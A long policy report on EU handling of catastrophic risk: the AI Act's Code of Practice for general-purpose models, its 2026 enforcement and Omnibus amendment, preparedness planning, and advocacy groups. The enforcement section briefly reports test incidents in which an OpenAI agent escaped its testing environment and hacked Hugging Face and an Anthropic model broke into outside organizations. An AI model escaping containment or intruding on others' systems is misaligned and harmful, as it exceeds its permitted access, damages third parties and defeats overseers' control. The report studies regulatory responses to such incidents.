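Technical standards normally supply such detail, but the European standards bodies can take up to three years to write them. The Act therefore allows a code of practice in the meantime. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other groups, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, was one of three chairs responsible for the safety chapter. The others were Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Matthias Samwald, according to AI Frontiers'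 *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025. Torchio and Goodger (2025) traced the changes in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second separated these from "additional" risks that providers only had to consider, including risks to fundamental rights. The final version dropped the list of additional risks, a commitment to protect whistleblowers and a requirement for providers to assess the adequacy of their own safety frameworks. It kept outside evaluation and some public reporting.

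The brief also describes how the process became less open. Experts in the working groups said the Commission stopped keeping them properly informed around the time of the third draft. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had reported that AI companies were getting privileged meetings and workshops, and the American government was pressing the EU to abandon the Code.

Signatories of the safety chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risks. They must also send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

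| Duty in the Act | What the safety chapter adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators must normally take part. |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and do not proceed if the model exceeds it. |
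| Report serious incidents | Notify the AI Office within 2 days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days of a serious security breach, 10 days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm. |
| Protect the model | Secure its parameters against theft by insiders and by outside attackers other than states. |

The weakest point is that companies set their own limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office can object to a limit that is too high, but the Code sets no number for it to enforce. A company has an incentive to set its limit high if it expects competitors to release similar models soon.

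Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

### What the safety groups asked for and what they got

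Outside evaluation was the most contested demand. Companies argued that the Act lets a provider test its own model, so the Code should leave outside testing voluntary. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a paper for the Berlin think tank interface, argued for making it mandatory because providers should not be the only judges of their own safety work. The final Code mostly requires it, with exceptions for a model that is as safe as one already assessed and for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are sensible, but a company might use the first for a series of small upgrades that add up to a large one.

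Pour Demain's clearest connection to the debate is through Torchio and Goodger, who thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with existential risk, for their contributions. Torchio and Goodger wanted the next revision of the Code to require companies to send interim reports to the AI Office before release, because regulators might otherwise discover a dangerous capability too late. They also asked for the whistleblower commitment to be restored and for more enforcement staff. Their thanks do not show which of these ideas came from Pour Demain.

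| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI experts, November 2023: keep foundation models in the Act | Adopted, with two levels of duties |
| Soder and Oueslati, March 2025: mandatory outside assessment | Mostly adopted, with exceptions |
| Civil-society groups and academics, July 2025: more public information on risk management | Summaries only, where needed |
| Torchio and Goodger, September 2025: interim reports before release | Not in the Code |
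| Torchio and Goodger: protection for whistleblowers | Not restored to the Code; the AI Office now has a reporting tool |

Pour Demain shares most of these aims, but there is no public evidence that any particular clause of the Act or the Code came from it. Torchio and Goodger write that the drafters preserved outside evaluation, so its supporters may at most have helped to defend an existing clause. Bengio had warned about loss of control for years and hardly needed a think tank to persuade him to include it. One MEP's list of declared meetings includes Pour Demain's EU branch, which is evidence of access.

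There is much stronger evidence that the French, German and Italian governments had influence. They made a specific demand, the negotiations stopped, and a weaker text appeared within weeks. This is partly because governments, unlike think tanks, have votes in the Council. A small group could produce similar evidence if it published distinctive wording that a later draft adopted.

### Cost, legal uncertainty and delay

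Companies that oppose the rules argue that compliance has a large fixed cost, which Google can afford more easily than a young company can. A start-up that hires five lawyers and safety specialists to handle the paperwork may have to hire five fewer engineers. The rules could then strengthen the American companies they are supposed to restrain, or drive investment out of Europe.

The usual reply is that the expensive duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which most start-ups never approach. A company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. The rules may even save such a company money, because the original provider must supply documentation that the company would otherwise have to request or work out for itself. This reply is convincing for the thousands of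 companies that build on existing models, but less so for Mistral, the French developer, which has to train very large models to compete with OpenAI and therefore takes on the extra duties.

The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to dismiss. The Code is supposed to clarify what the law expects of companies, but according to its stated objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Some experts also think the Code goes further than the Act allows. In *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, Constantin (2026) reported that Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister and later a senior executive at Meta, called the Act a "dog's dinner" designed before ChatGPT. He is right that the negotiators attached the general-purpose rules to a law designed for something else. But as the article's title suggests, he does not conclude that companies should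 be left to check themselves.

In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Mistral and ASML, asked the EU to suspend the main duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years. They argued that companies could not prepare for rules whose details did not exist yet. This was a good argument for high-risk systems, because the standards bodies were late, but it was weaker for general-purpose models once the Code came out a week later. Mistral signed the Code despite having asked for the delay.

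### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

Digital-rights groups had nearly the opposite objection. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen, protested that the third draft had moved child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and risks to fundamental rights into a voluntary appendix. Addressing loss of control remained compulsory, although it has not yet caused a catastrophe and sexual deepfakes already had many victims.

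The Act gives them a strong legal argument because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final Code for no longer dividing systemic risks into two classes. It still treats them differently, because every signatory must assess the four dangers on the Code's list but decides for itself whether other risks, such as large-scale discrimination, are systemic for its model. The human-rights group WITNESS saw the final text as a significant step forward for rights but criticized the Commission's closed-door meetings with industry.

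Someone worried mainly about catastrophe can reply that other laws already cover many present harms. If a hiring program rejects a person because of her ethnicity, she can rely on anti-discrimination and data-protection law, and the Act has separate rules for hiring software. No other EU law requires a developer to check whether it might lose control of a model. Leaving present harms to other rules is reasonable as long as those rules are in force, but in 2026 the EU postponed some of the most important ones.

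### The simplification package

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake it for a broad pause.

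| Rules | Previous date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Two new bans, on AI for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

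The executives got a delay for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. The Code probably helped protect the general-purpose rules, since nobody could say that companies were still waiting for guidance. If so, finishing it under pressure in July 2025 did more for those rules than one would expect of a voluntary code.

The outcome also strengthens the digital-rights groups' complaint, because the rules on catastrophic risk took effect on time while job applicants must wait 16 months longer for protection against biased software. The new bans address part of the March 2025 letter, though they came through an amendment to the Act rather than through the Code.

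The Omnibus also clarified the AI Office's role. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, except in areas reserved for national authorities, such as policing and border control. The Office can therefore examine both a chatbot and the model behind it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

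Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, which is the percentage for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

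The office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot issue fines, had about 250 employees in 2025. Torchio and Goodger's requests included more staff for the office. This may matter more than any change to the Code, because an office that cannot test a model has to rely on the company's account of it.

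The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

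Regnier was answering a question about accidents during tests. In the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. In October Virkkunen said that the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor people's use of the models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the investigation the first test of the new rules.

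Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these accidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent entered another company's computers. The companies could answer that "testing in real-world conditions" means planned product trials, not escapes. Their argument would be weaker for a model already on sale, because its provider has to manage its risks for as long as people use it.

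The accidents support the warning that Torchio and Goodger gave a year earlier, with help from Pour Demain, that the Code does too little about models before release. An escaped agent can do damage during a test, but the full report on a model is not due until the company releases the model. If the lawyers are right, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again, because even a stricter Code could not extend it to activities that it exempts. By early December 2026, the known steps were requests for information rather than fines or recalls, and the Commission had not yet had to defend its interpretation in court.

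## Catastrophic risk in the EU's foresight and preparedness policy

The AI Act regulates companies whose models might cause a catastrophe. The EU also has policies for foreseeing dangers of every kind and coping with those it fails to prevent. Officials designed these policies mainly for floods, pandemics and war, but they could also cover much larger disasters.

### How EU foresight works

Strategic foresight is the structured study of possible futures. Governments use it to test how present policy would fare in several different futures, whereas forecasters try to identify the most likely one. The Commission has published a strategic foresight report in most years since 2020. In the 2025 report, it called for guardrails on emerging high-impact technologies and for decisions that take account of future Europeans (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

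The Policy Lab is part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Its staff practise horizon scanning, the search for "weak signals", which are early and often minor signs of a change that might become important. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network linking the Commission, Parliament, Council and other EU bodies, does its own horizon scanning.

Officials can use foresight as part of the evidence they gather before proposing a law. The Joint Research Centre (2024) gives the example of scenarios for the countryside in 2040, which directly informed the Commission's long-term vision for rural areas. Unlike Dutch ministers, who must respond to their scientific council, the Commission is not obliged to respond to foresight studies.

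### Forty risks from ten short stories

The Joint Research Centre's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024) was a first attempt to use foresight to find risks that ordinary risk assessment overlooks. The team turned weak signals into ten short stories, each set in a different future. In workshops, more than 60 people used a "futures wheel" to trace the consequences of events in the stories. They started with an event, added two knock-on effects, and ended with a risk or an opportunity. For example, hackers might make the internet unreliable, people might lose faith in digital payments and return to cash, and black markets might then grow.

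The workshops produced 44 possible developments and 40 risks, which the team sorted into ten clusters. In a Delphi survey, where participants can revise their answers after seeing other people's, 92 respondents then rated each risk on a scale that Nick Bostrom published in 2013. Its "scope" runs from one person to almost all generations of humanity, and its "severity" from barely noticeable to crushing. A risk counts as existential if it is crushing and affects almost all generations. It counts as globally catastrophic if it does significant harm worldwide. That threshold is much lower than the death of a tenth of humanity, and a severe global recession might meet it.

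Respondents judged three risks to be potentially existential on their own: environmental degradation, environmental disasters, and humans losing power. The third belongs to a cluster called "end of dominance of humans", which covers both AI that surpasses human abilities and legal rights for animals and ecosystems, so it is unclear how many respondents had AI in mind.

The broad categories may also explain why war and disease are not on the list. The study includes "armed conflicts" and "physical health issues", and humanity would survive most examples of either. Someone could rate armed conflicts as endurable and still think a nuclear war would not be.

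The published rating for each risk is the most common answer, which can hide disagreement. If 30 of the 92 respondents chose the widest scope and the rest split 25, 20 and 17 among three narrower ones, the study would report the widest scope, although two-thirds of respondents had chosen a narrower one. The ratings also leave out how likely each risk is, so a government cannot use them alone to decide what to prepare for first.

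### From the pandemic to the Preparedness Union

Preparedness is the capacity to anticipate, withstand and respond to crises of any kind. COVID-19 showed that the EU had little of it. In March 2020 Germany and France restricted exports of masks, even to other member states, while Italian hospitals were running short. The EU later bought vaccines jointly and set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA).

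In 2024 the Commission asked Sauli Niinistö, who had just stepped down as president of Finland, how the EU could prepare for crises and war. Finland has long maintained shelters and emergency stocks and involved businesses and citizens in its planning. In his October 2024 report, Niinistö called for a change of mindset and a stronger role for the EU in supporting national governments. He also wanted at least a fifth of the EU budget to contribute to security and preparedness.

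The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (March 2025) sets out 30 actions. In it, the Commission admits that EU crisis management is mostly reactive, split between many institutions and short of resources. It promises an "all-hazards" approach, which means preparing for natural and man-made dangers together instead of writing a separate plan for each.

| Measure announced in March 2025 | Progress by early December 2026 |
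|---|---|
| Guidelines for households to manage alone for at least 72 hours | Published in November 2026; not binding |
| Annual EU Preparedness Day | Proposed for every 23 October from 2027 |
| EU stockpiling strategy | Published in July 2025 |
| Strategy for vaccines, medicines and other medical countermeasures | Published in July 2025; five detailed roadmaps in November 2026 |
| Revision of the law on the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which countries send each other help | Proposed in July 2025 |
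| Comprehensive EU risk and threat assessment | Planned for 2026 |

The 72-hour guidelines have attracted the most attention. Euronews' *72 hours without help* (2026) reports that households should have enough food, water and medicine for three days, an evacuation bag and an emergency plan. If most people can look after themselves for that long, rescuers can first help those who cannot. According to EUbusiness' *EU issues guidelines on how Europeans can prepare for a crisis* (2026), the Commission also issued guidance on teaching preparedness in schools, including disabled people in planning, and communicating risks. Under a further recommendation, also voluntary, governments would test whether their civil-protection contact points could keep working during a disruption.

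For catastrophic risks, the comprehensive assessment matters more than any of these. It is supposed to combine scientific evidence, satellite data and national intelligence, and examine how one disaster leads to another. In a September 2025 progress report, the European Commission planned it for 2026. The Commission has promised to present it to Parliament and the Council only "when relevant", so outsiders may find it hard to check whether it covers extreme cases.

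National governments also limit what the Commission can do. Preparedness is mainly a national responsibility, and BST Europe, which analyses EU policy, reports that only eight member states favour a stronger EU role. This helps explain why so much of what the Commission has delivered is advice.

### Four catastrophes the plans might have to cover

The EU is best prepared for a pandemic, perhaps including an engineered one. HERA can buy medical supplies, and under contracts signed in 2023 manufacturers keep capacity ready for 325 million vaccine doses a year. Giving all 450 million people in the EU two doses from this capacity alone would take almost three years, though other factories would help, as they did in 2021.

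The Brussels Times' *Health emergency blueprints spotlight various EU vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the five roadmaps, each of which uses a known threat as a "prototype" for similar ones. Influenza represents respiratory diseases, Ebola represents diseases spread by direct contact, and dengue represents diseases carried by mosquitoes. The other two roadmaps cover nerve agents and bacteria that resist last-resort antibiotics. Using prototypes is a sensible way to prepare for a new natural virus, because work on one virus often helps against its relatives. But an engineered pathogen could spread like influenza and kill as high a share of those infected as Ebola, or escape existing vaccines. The EU would then depend on preventing the attack and on measures that work against almost any pathogen, such as good respirators for essential workers.

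Much of the harm from a nuclear war would come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years, like the volcanic particles that Stauffer and colleagues describe. Climate and crop models suggest that a full-scale war between Russia and the United States could reduce world crop production by about 90 per cent. The EU's reserve of emergency equipment, rescEU, includes supplies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies, which would help after a reactor accident but would not prevent crop losses.

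The stockpiling plans mention food only as a possibility, and an expert group on food crises shares information but holds no food stocks. If European harvests halved for a year and imports stopped, the shortfall would equal about 180 days of normal consumption, and households' three-day supplies would cover less than 2 per cent of it. Larger reserves would help, and Finland has decided to keep about nine months' worth of grain. Farmers feed more than half of the EU's cereals to livestock, and planning to divert animal feed to people would cost less than building larger reserves. The strategy's actions include no plan for this or for rationing. If harvests fell by 90 per cent for several years, larger reserves and diverted feed together would still not be enough.

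A very large volcanic eruption would call for almost the same food plan. If such eruptions have a one-in-six chance of happening each century, as Stauffer and colleagues estimate, the chance during the EU's next seven-year budget is about 1.3 per cent. The EU can supply satellite images and help with evacuations, which would be useful in an eruption on Sicily or the Canary Islands. The European Commission's *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025) lists volcanoes alongside earthquakes and tsunamis, and reports that only five of 37 countries named volcanoes as a key risk in 2023. Poland has little reason to list them because it has no active volcanoes, but a very large eruption in Indonesia could ruin Polish harvests.

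The EU's main instrument for loss of control over AI is the AI Act, which aims at prevention. The preparedness strategy adds general measures that might help, such as secure communications and continuity plans for essential services. But its actions do not link the AI Office, which receives reports of serious AI incidents, to the new crisis coordination hub. They also do not establish who could order a data centre to disconnect a system, or how hospitals would work if governments had to shut down networks across several countries.

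### Why plans based on past disasters can miss new ones

The Commission's *Second update* compares the key risks that countries reported in different years. The number of participating countries rose from 34 to 37.

| Hazard | Countries naming it in 2015 | Countries naming it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 88% | 86% |
| Nuclear and radiological | 68% | 81% |
| Human health | 74% | 78% |
| Drought | 35% | 78% |
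| Volcanic eruption | 26% | 14% |

Drought rose fastest, and Europe had severe droughts in 2018 and 2022. Governments were right to learn from them, but they cannot learn this way from a disaster that has never happened. The Commission's list has no heading for AI, partly because the latest national reports date from 2023, before the Joint Research Centre published its finding about humans losing power.

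The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the annual risk of nuclear war were 3.7 per cent, the world would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 only makes annual risks much above 3.7 per cent unlikely. If the annual risk of an AI catastrophe were 50 per cent, humanity would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of getting through the four years since ChatGPT appeared. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but four years without a catastrophe are too few to rule it out.

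Supporters of all-hazards planning can answer that it does not depend on predicting the cause of a disaster. A field hospital can treat victims of an earthquake, a war or something nobody has imagined. The Brussels Times' *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems* (2026) describes a recent Joint Research Centre study that takes this approach. The study sets out 12 capabilities to strengthen by 2040, including early warning, cyber resilience and the continuity of essential services. Most of the 12 would be useful in all four cases above.

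This is the best argument for the EU's approach, but general plans still contain assumptions from past disasters. Under the Civil Protection Mechanism, unaffected countries help one that has been hit, and can send aircraft when forests burn in Greece, for example. A worldwide harvest failure would hit every country at once, so governments might keep their food as they kept their masks in 2020. The 72-hour guidelines assume that help will arrive within days, but an AI system that had escaped control might interfere with the computers that coordinate the response.

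Foresight is supposed to correct such assumptions, but it can do so only if those who commission and carry it out consider unprecedented cases. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) presents three scenarios written for the Dutch intelligence service and the country's digital-infrastructure authority. The scenarios extrapolate from current trends in narrow AI and explicitly exclude artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable and adaptable as humans across most tasks. This makes them easier to defend, but it leaves out a case in which good advice would be particularly valuable.

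AI specialists are less willing to set extreme outcomes aside. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. The survey defined a catastrophe as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The results support planning for serious harm from AI but provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

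Climate planners face a similar problem with tipping points, thresholds beyond which ice sheets or ocean currents change irreversibly. *How can we prepare to face the risks of today*, from the environmental research partnership PEER, summarizes a review of 38 reports from EU institutions. It recommends that the EU include tipping points in its planning because at least five of the 16 known ones could be crossed if warming exceeds 1.5°C. Planners can use climate models of these changes even though nobody has seen them happen. There are no comparable models for loss of control over AI, so planners would have to rely more on exercises and invented scenarios.

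### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations writes such scenarios for EU officials. Its founders, Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot, were outsiders to Brussels. Schuurman had co-founded the software company Elastic, and de Groot had worked in conservation. Two philanthropic foundations provided its initial funding.

In March 2025 Thomas Lingard, previously head of sustainability at the consumer-goods company Unilever, became chief executive of the Centre for Future Generations. The centre then made foresight and governance part of its four technology programmes. It also created an "incubator" for short projects, the first of which is about data centres' energy use. The centre had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff that year.

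The AI and biotechnology programmes are the most closely related to existential risk. The AI team published five scenarios of how society might change as AI advances, and the biotechnology team lobbies for safeguards against misuse. The climate programme is developing scenarios to 2035 for governing attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which could cause international conflict if one country acted alone. The neurotechnology programme raised a reasonable privacy concern that has little to do with the survival of civilization. It found 271 companies and warned that many sell brain-sensing devices as wellness products, outside the rules for medical equipment.

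| What the centre asked for | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A "CERN for AI", a European institution for research on trustworthy AI | The Commission has backed large shared computing centres and a virtual research institute |
| Biosecurity in the preparedness and medical countermeasures strategies | Both cover biological threats |
| Biosecurity safeguards in the European Biotech Act | The Commission's proposal of December 2025 includes screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
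| A Biotech Act that goes beyond health | The proposal deals mainly with health |

The proposal on DNA screening is probably the most important of these for existential risk. Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order pieces of its genetic material from a company, and screening gives the company a chance to notice. Screening is also one of the few measures that would make an engineered pandemic less likely instead of only reducing the damage. The centre was among several groups that had raised biosecurity concerns with the Commission by January 2025, so it may deserve some credit for the proposal, but no public evidence shows how much.

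The centre's claim about the CERN for AI is weaker. It credits its January 2025 blueprint with helping to move the idea to the top of the EU's agenda, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already raised it in 2024, before either of the centre's two reports on it, and a network of European AI researchers had campaigned for it since 2018. The centre may have influenced the details, but the Commission's computing centres are meant largely to make Europe more competitive, a different goal from making AI trustworthy.

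The centre also reports that the Commission's 2025 foresight report referred to some of the centre's thinking on AI and jobs. A reference is better evidence of influence than a meeting because anyone can look it up. However, this one concerns employment rather than loss of control, and the Commission had plenty of other advice on employment.

### The case for putting war and supply shocks first

Many European officials would object that the EU has more urgent things to pay for. Russia is fighting in Ukraine, and the Commission's strategy describes sabotage and cyberattacks as a permanent part of life. The Euronews article *Europe’s rearmament faces a reality check, leaked EU document reveals* (2026) reports that the EU's military readiness plans are at risk despite record defence spending. Another Euronews article later that month, *Europe is stepping up, but not fast enough, EU military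 chief warns* (2026), carried a similar warning.

The argument has a lot in its favour. War and energy shortages have already harmed Europeans this decade, and governments know roughly what to buy to protect against them. Better defences might also deter a Russian attack on an EU country, which is one of the more plausible ways a nuclear war could begin. A March 2026 conference to review the preparedness strategy's first year concentrated on Ukraine and wildfires, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks 1 year of its Preparedness Union Strategy* (2026).

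Expert surveys can reinforce this order of priorities. IEU Monitoring (2025) describes one in which almost 400 European specialists rated the likelihood and impact of 30 risks. The European University Institute's *Global Risks to the EU 2025* (2025) reports the results and places the use of nuclear weapons by Russia among the "moderate" risks. That may be reasonable for 2025, the year the survey covered, but a government that builds food reserves needs to think about decades, over which a small yearly risk adds up.

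Preparing for catastrophes need not take much money from defence. EU governments spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, and a thousandth of that is €343 million a year. If spending that much cut the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of the EU's population by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 45,000 people in the EU on average, not counting people elsewhere or future generations. Nobody can show that the money would reduce the risk by this much, but DNA screening and a plan for using animal feed would cost governments far less than €343 million.

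Officials' time may be scarcer than money, because the people who would plan for a volcanic winter are already busy with Ukraine and wildfires. The most realistic course is probably to extend the plans they are writing anyway. *Not just an addendum* (2026), from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), argues that preparedness efforts remain fragmented and proposes an EU capability for planning resilience as part of defence. Planners there would have to work out how to feed people if a war cut off imports, and could then consider what would change if harvests also failed for three years.

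## The Existential Risk Observatory and the case for warning the public

European officials spend most of their time on dangers that voters already know about. Otto Barten, an engineer who had sold an electric-car charging start-up, founded the Existential Risk Observatory to make more voters aware of the risk of human extinction. Most of its warnings have been about AI.

### Why Barten chose the public

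Barten expected greater public awareness to have five benefits. More talented people would want to work on existential risk, governments and donors would spend more on it, and new institutes would study it. Politicians who already knew about the risk would give it higher priority. The field would also attract a wider range of people, so its members would be less likely to all overlook the same problem.

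In 2021 the Existential Risk Observatory also knew of no other organization that focused on informing the public about existential risk. If the first few articles on a subject change more minds than later ones, a new organization could achieve a lot on a small budget.

Neglect is a good reason to start work only if the work does good, and some groups, such as the Simon Institute, deliberately avoided public campaigns. The five benefits are not equally likely. Adam Gleave, for example, thought AI safety had too few mentors for its beginners, so he might not have welcomed thousands more beginners. The argument is strongest for political priority, because politicians have a reason to act on issues their voters raise.

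Many others now warn the public too. PauseAI, a movement that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, has protested in Brussels and London, and in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barten can no longer argue that nobody else is doing this, so the case for the Observatory depends more on whether warnings work.

### Two newspaper articles

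The Observatory counted seven articles about AI and existential risk that Dutch national newspapers printed in 2021 without its help. It added two, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in *Het Parool*, an Amsterdam paper. That was a 29 per cent increase, above its target of 25 per cent. A single article would have been a 14 per cent increase.

The measure had also become narrower. Barten had set the target for articles in major news outlets that mentioned "existential risk" in a relevant context, but the result covered only print articles about existential risk and AI. If the wider count had been 20 articles, for example, the same two would have increased it by 10 per cent.

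The two articles show that a new group without a reputation could get into large newspapers, but they cannot show that Dutch interest was growing. If newspapers print an average of seven such articles a year and the number varies at random, they will print nine or more in roughly one year out of four.

The Observatory also estimated how many people it had reached. The two newspapers claimed about 1.2 million readers between them, and the Observatory cited research in which 15 to 20 per cent of people who read an opinion piece changed their minds, and for about half of them the change lasted. These figures imply 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of mind, but only if every newspaper reader read the article. If one in twenty did, the range falls to 4,500 to 6,000, which would still be a good result for two articles.

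Other groups could copy the method. The Observatory found academics to work with, hired a former journalist as a freelance press officer, and wrote to journalists already interested in the subject. When one newspaper turned an article down, the Observatory tried another. It preferred newspapers to social media partly because an opinion piece leaves room for nuance, though it also paid for social-media campaigns that reached about 300,000 people.

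### From opinion pieces to members of parliament

For 2022, the Observatory compared six countries by how much they needed more awareness and how well the Observatory could work there. It rated the need as high in the United States and China, but thought it could do little in China. The Netherlands scored relatively low on need and relatively high on capacity. The Observatory chose the Netherlands and the United States, aiming for three articles in leading media in each. Starting at home made sense for a trial, although the Netherlands has no leading AI developer to regulate, and Dutch voters influence AI mainly through the EU and the chip-equipment maker ASML.

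In 2022, a large Dutch newspaper published two more opinion pieces, which urged the government to take easy first steps, such as funding more AI safety research. A prominent columnist then wrote about the subject, and another journalist proposed a public debate. The Observatory concluded that people mostly learn about existential risk from people they know, and it held drinks where journalists and other opinion-makers could meet researchers. It was now trying to inform the people who lead public debate and, through them, everyone else. This approach is closer to the Simon Institute's work with small groups than the phrase "warning the public" suggests.

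The debate took place in 2023 at Pakhuis de Zwijger, an Amsterdam debate centre, and all 320 free tickets were taken. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, spoke by video link. Two members of parliament then joined a panel: Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, the largest governing party at the time, and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The event cost less than €2,000 and took two people about four weeks of full-time work. Both politicians asked for a further meeting, and one suggested discussing "what politics should do". The Existential Risk Observatory kept its expectations modest, since AI risk is one of about fifty issues for a member of parliament.

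Several people in the audience wanted more disagreement. The Observatory had not invited a sceptic because it wanted to persuade the politicians and thought that sceptics get a hearing elsewhere. It seems to have underrated the risk that a politician who has heard only one side will abandon it at the first good objection, and perhaps trust the organizers less afterwards.

### The Dutch motion on AI safety research

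By then the Dutch parliament had voted on AI safety. On 28 March 2023 Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, of the liberal party D66, asked the government in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) to consider how to encourage new scientific research on AI safety, for example through the research council NWO. Her main reasons were that AI was developing faster and faster and that the Scientific Council for Government Policy had warned that AI should conform to society's norms and values. The motion did not mention extinction or catastrophe, and a study of unfair hiring software could arguably count as the research she asked for.

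The motion came up in a short debate about the government's own use of algorithms. She had 17 seconds of speaking time left when she turned to it, according to the lower house (Tweede Kamer) record of the debate, *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023). Most of the other motions were about discrimination, privacy and a public register of algorithms. The state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, left the decision on AI safety research to the house.

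A week later, on 4 April, the house adopted the motion unanimously. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023) shows that the same members rejected a motion that would have required public bodies to register all high-risk algorithms that year. Parties from the far left to the far right could agree on AI safety research partly because the motion asked ministers only to consider how to encourage it.

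Some evidence suggests that the Observatory contributed. It had asked for this kind of research in a national newspaper the year before, and it had met several members of parliament or their assistants before its first debate. But others wanted the same thing. *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023), from the large Dutch research institute TNO, supported an open letter's call that month for much more funding for AI safety research. The motion cited the Scientific Council, not the Observatory.

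The Observatory's debates cannot have caused the motion because both took place after the vote. Dekker-Abdulaziz was a panelist at the second, and Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it* introduced her as the author of a motion parliament had already accepted. In its account of the first debate, the Observatory mentions the motion without claiming credit for it. Only Dekker-Abdulaziz and her staff could say where the idea for the motion came from.

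The motion's effect on the government is even harder to find. In January 2024 ministers published a vision on generative AI. The Dutch government's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024) presents it as the answer to a different motion, by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, that had asked for such a vision. An annex, the Dutch government's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, lists four motions that the vision answered wholly or in part, and the one on safety research is not among them. The vision does mention ROBUST, a ten-year programme with 17 AI laboratories and 170 doctoral students, but ROBUST started at the beginning of 2023, so the motion could not have caused it. No known government report describes how ministers carried out the safety research motion.

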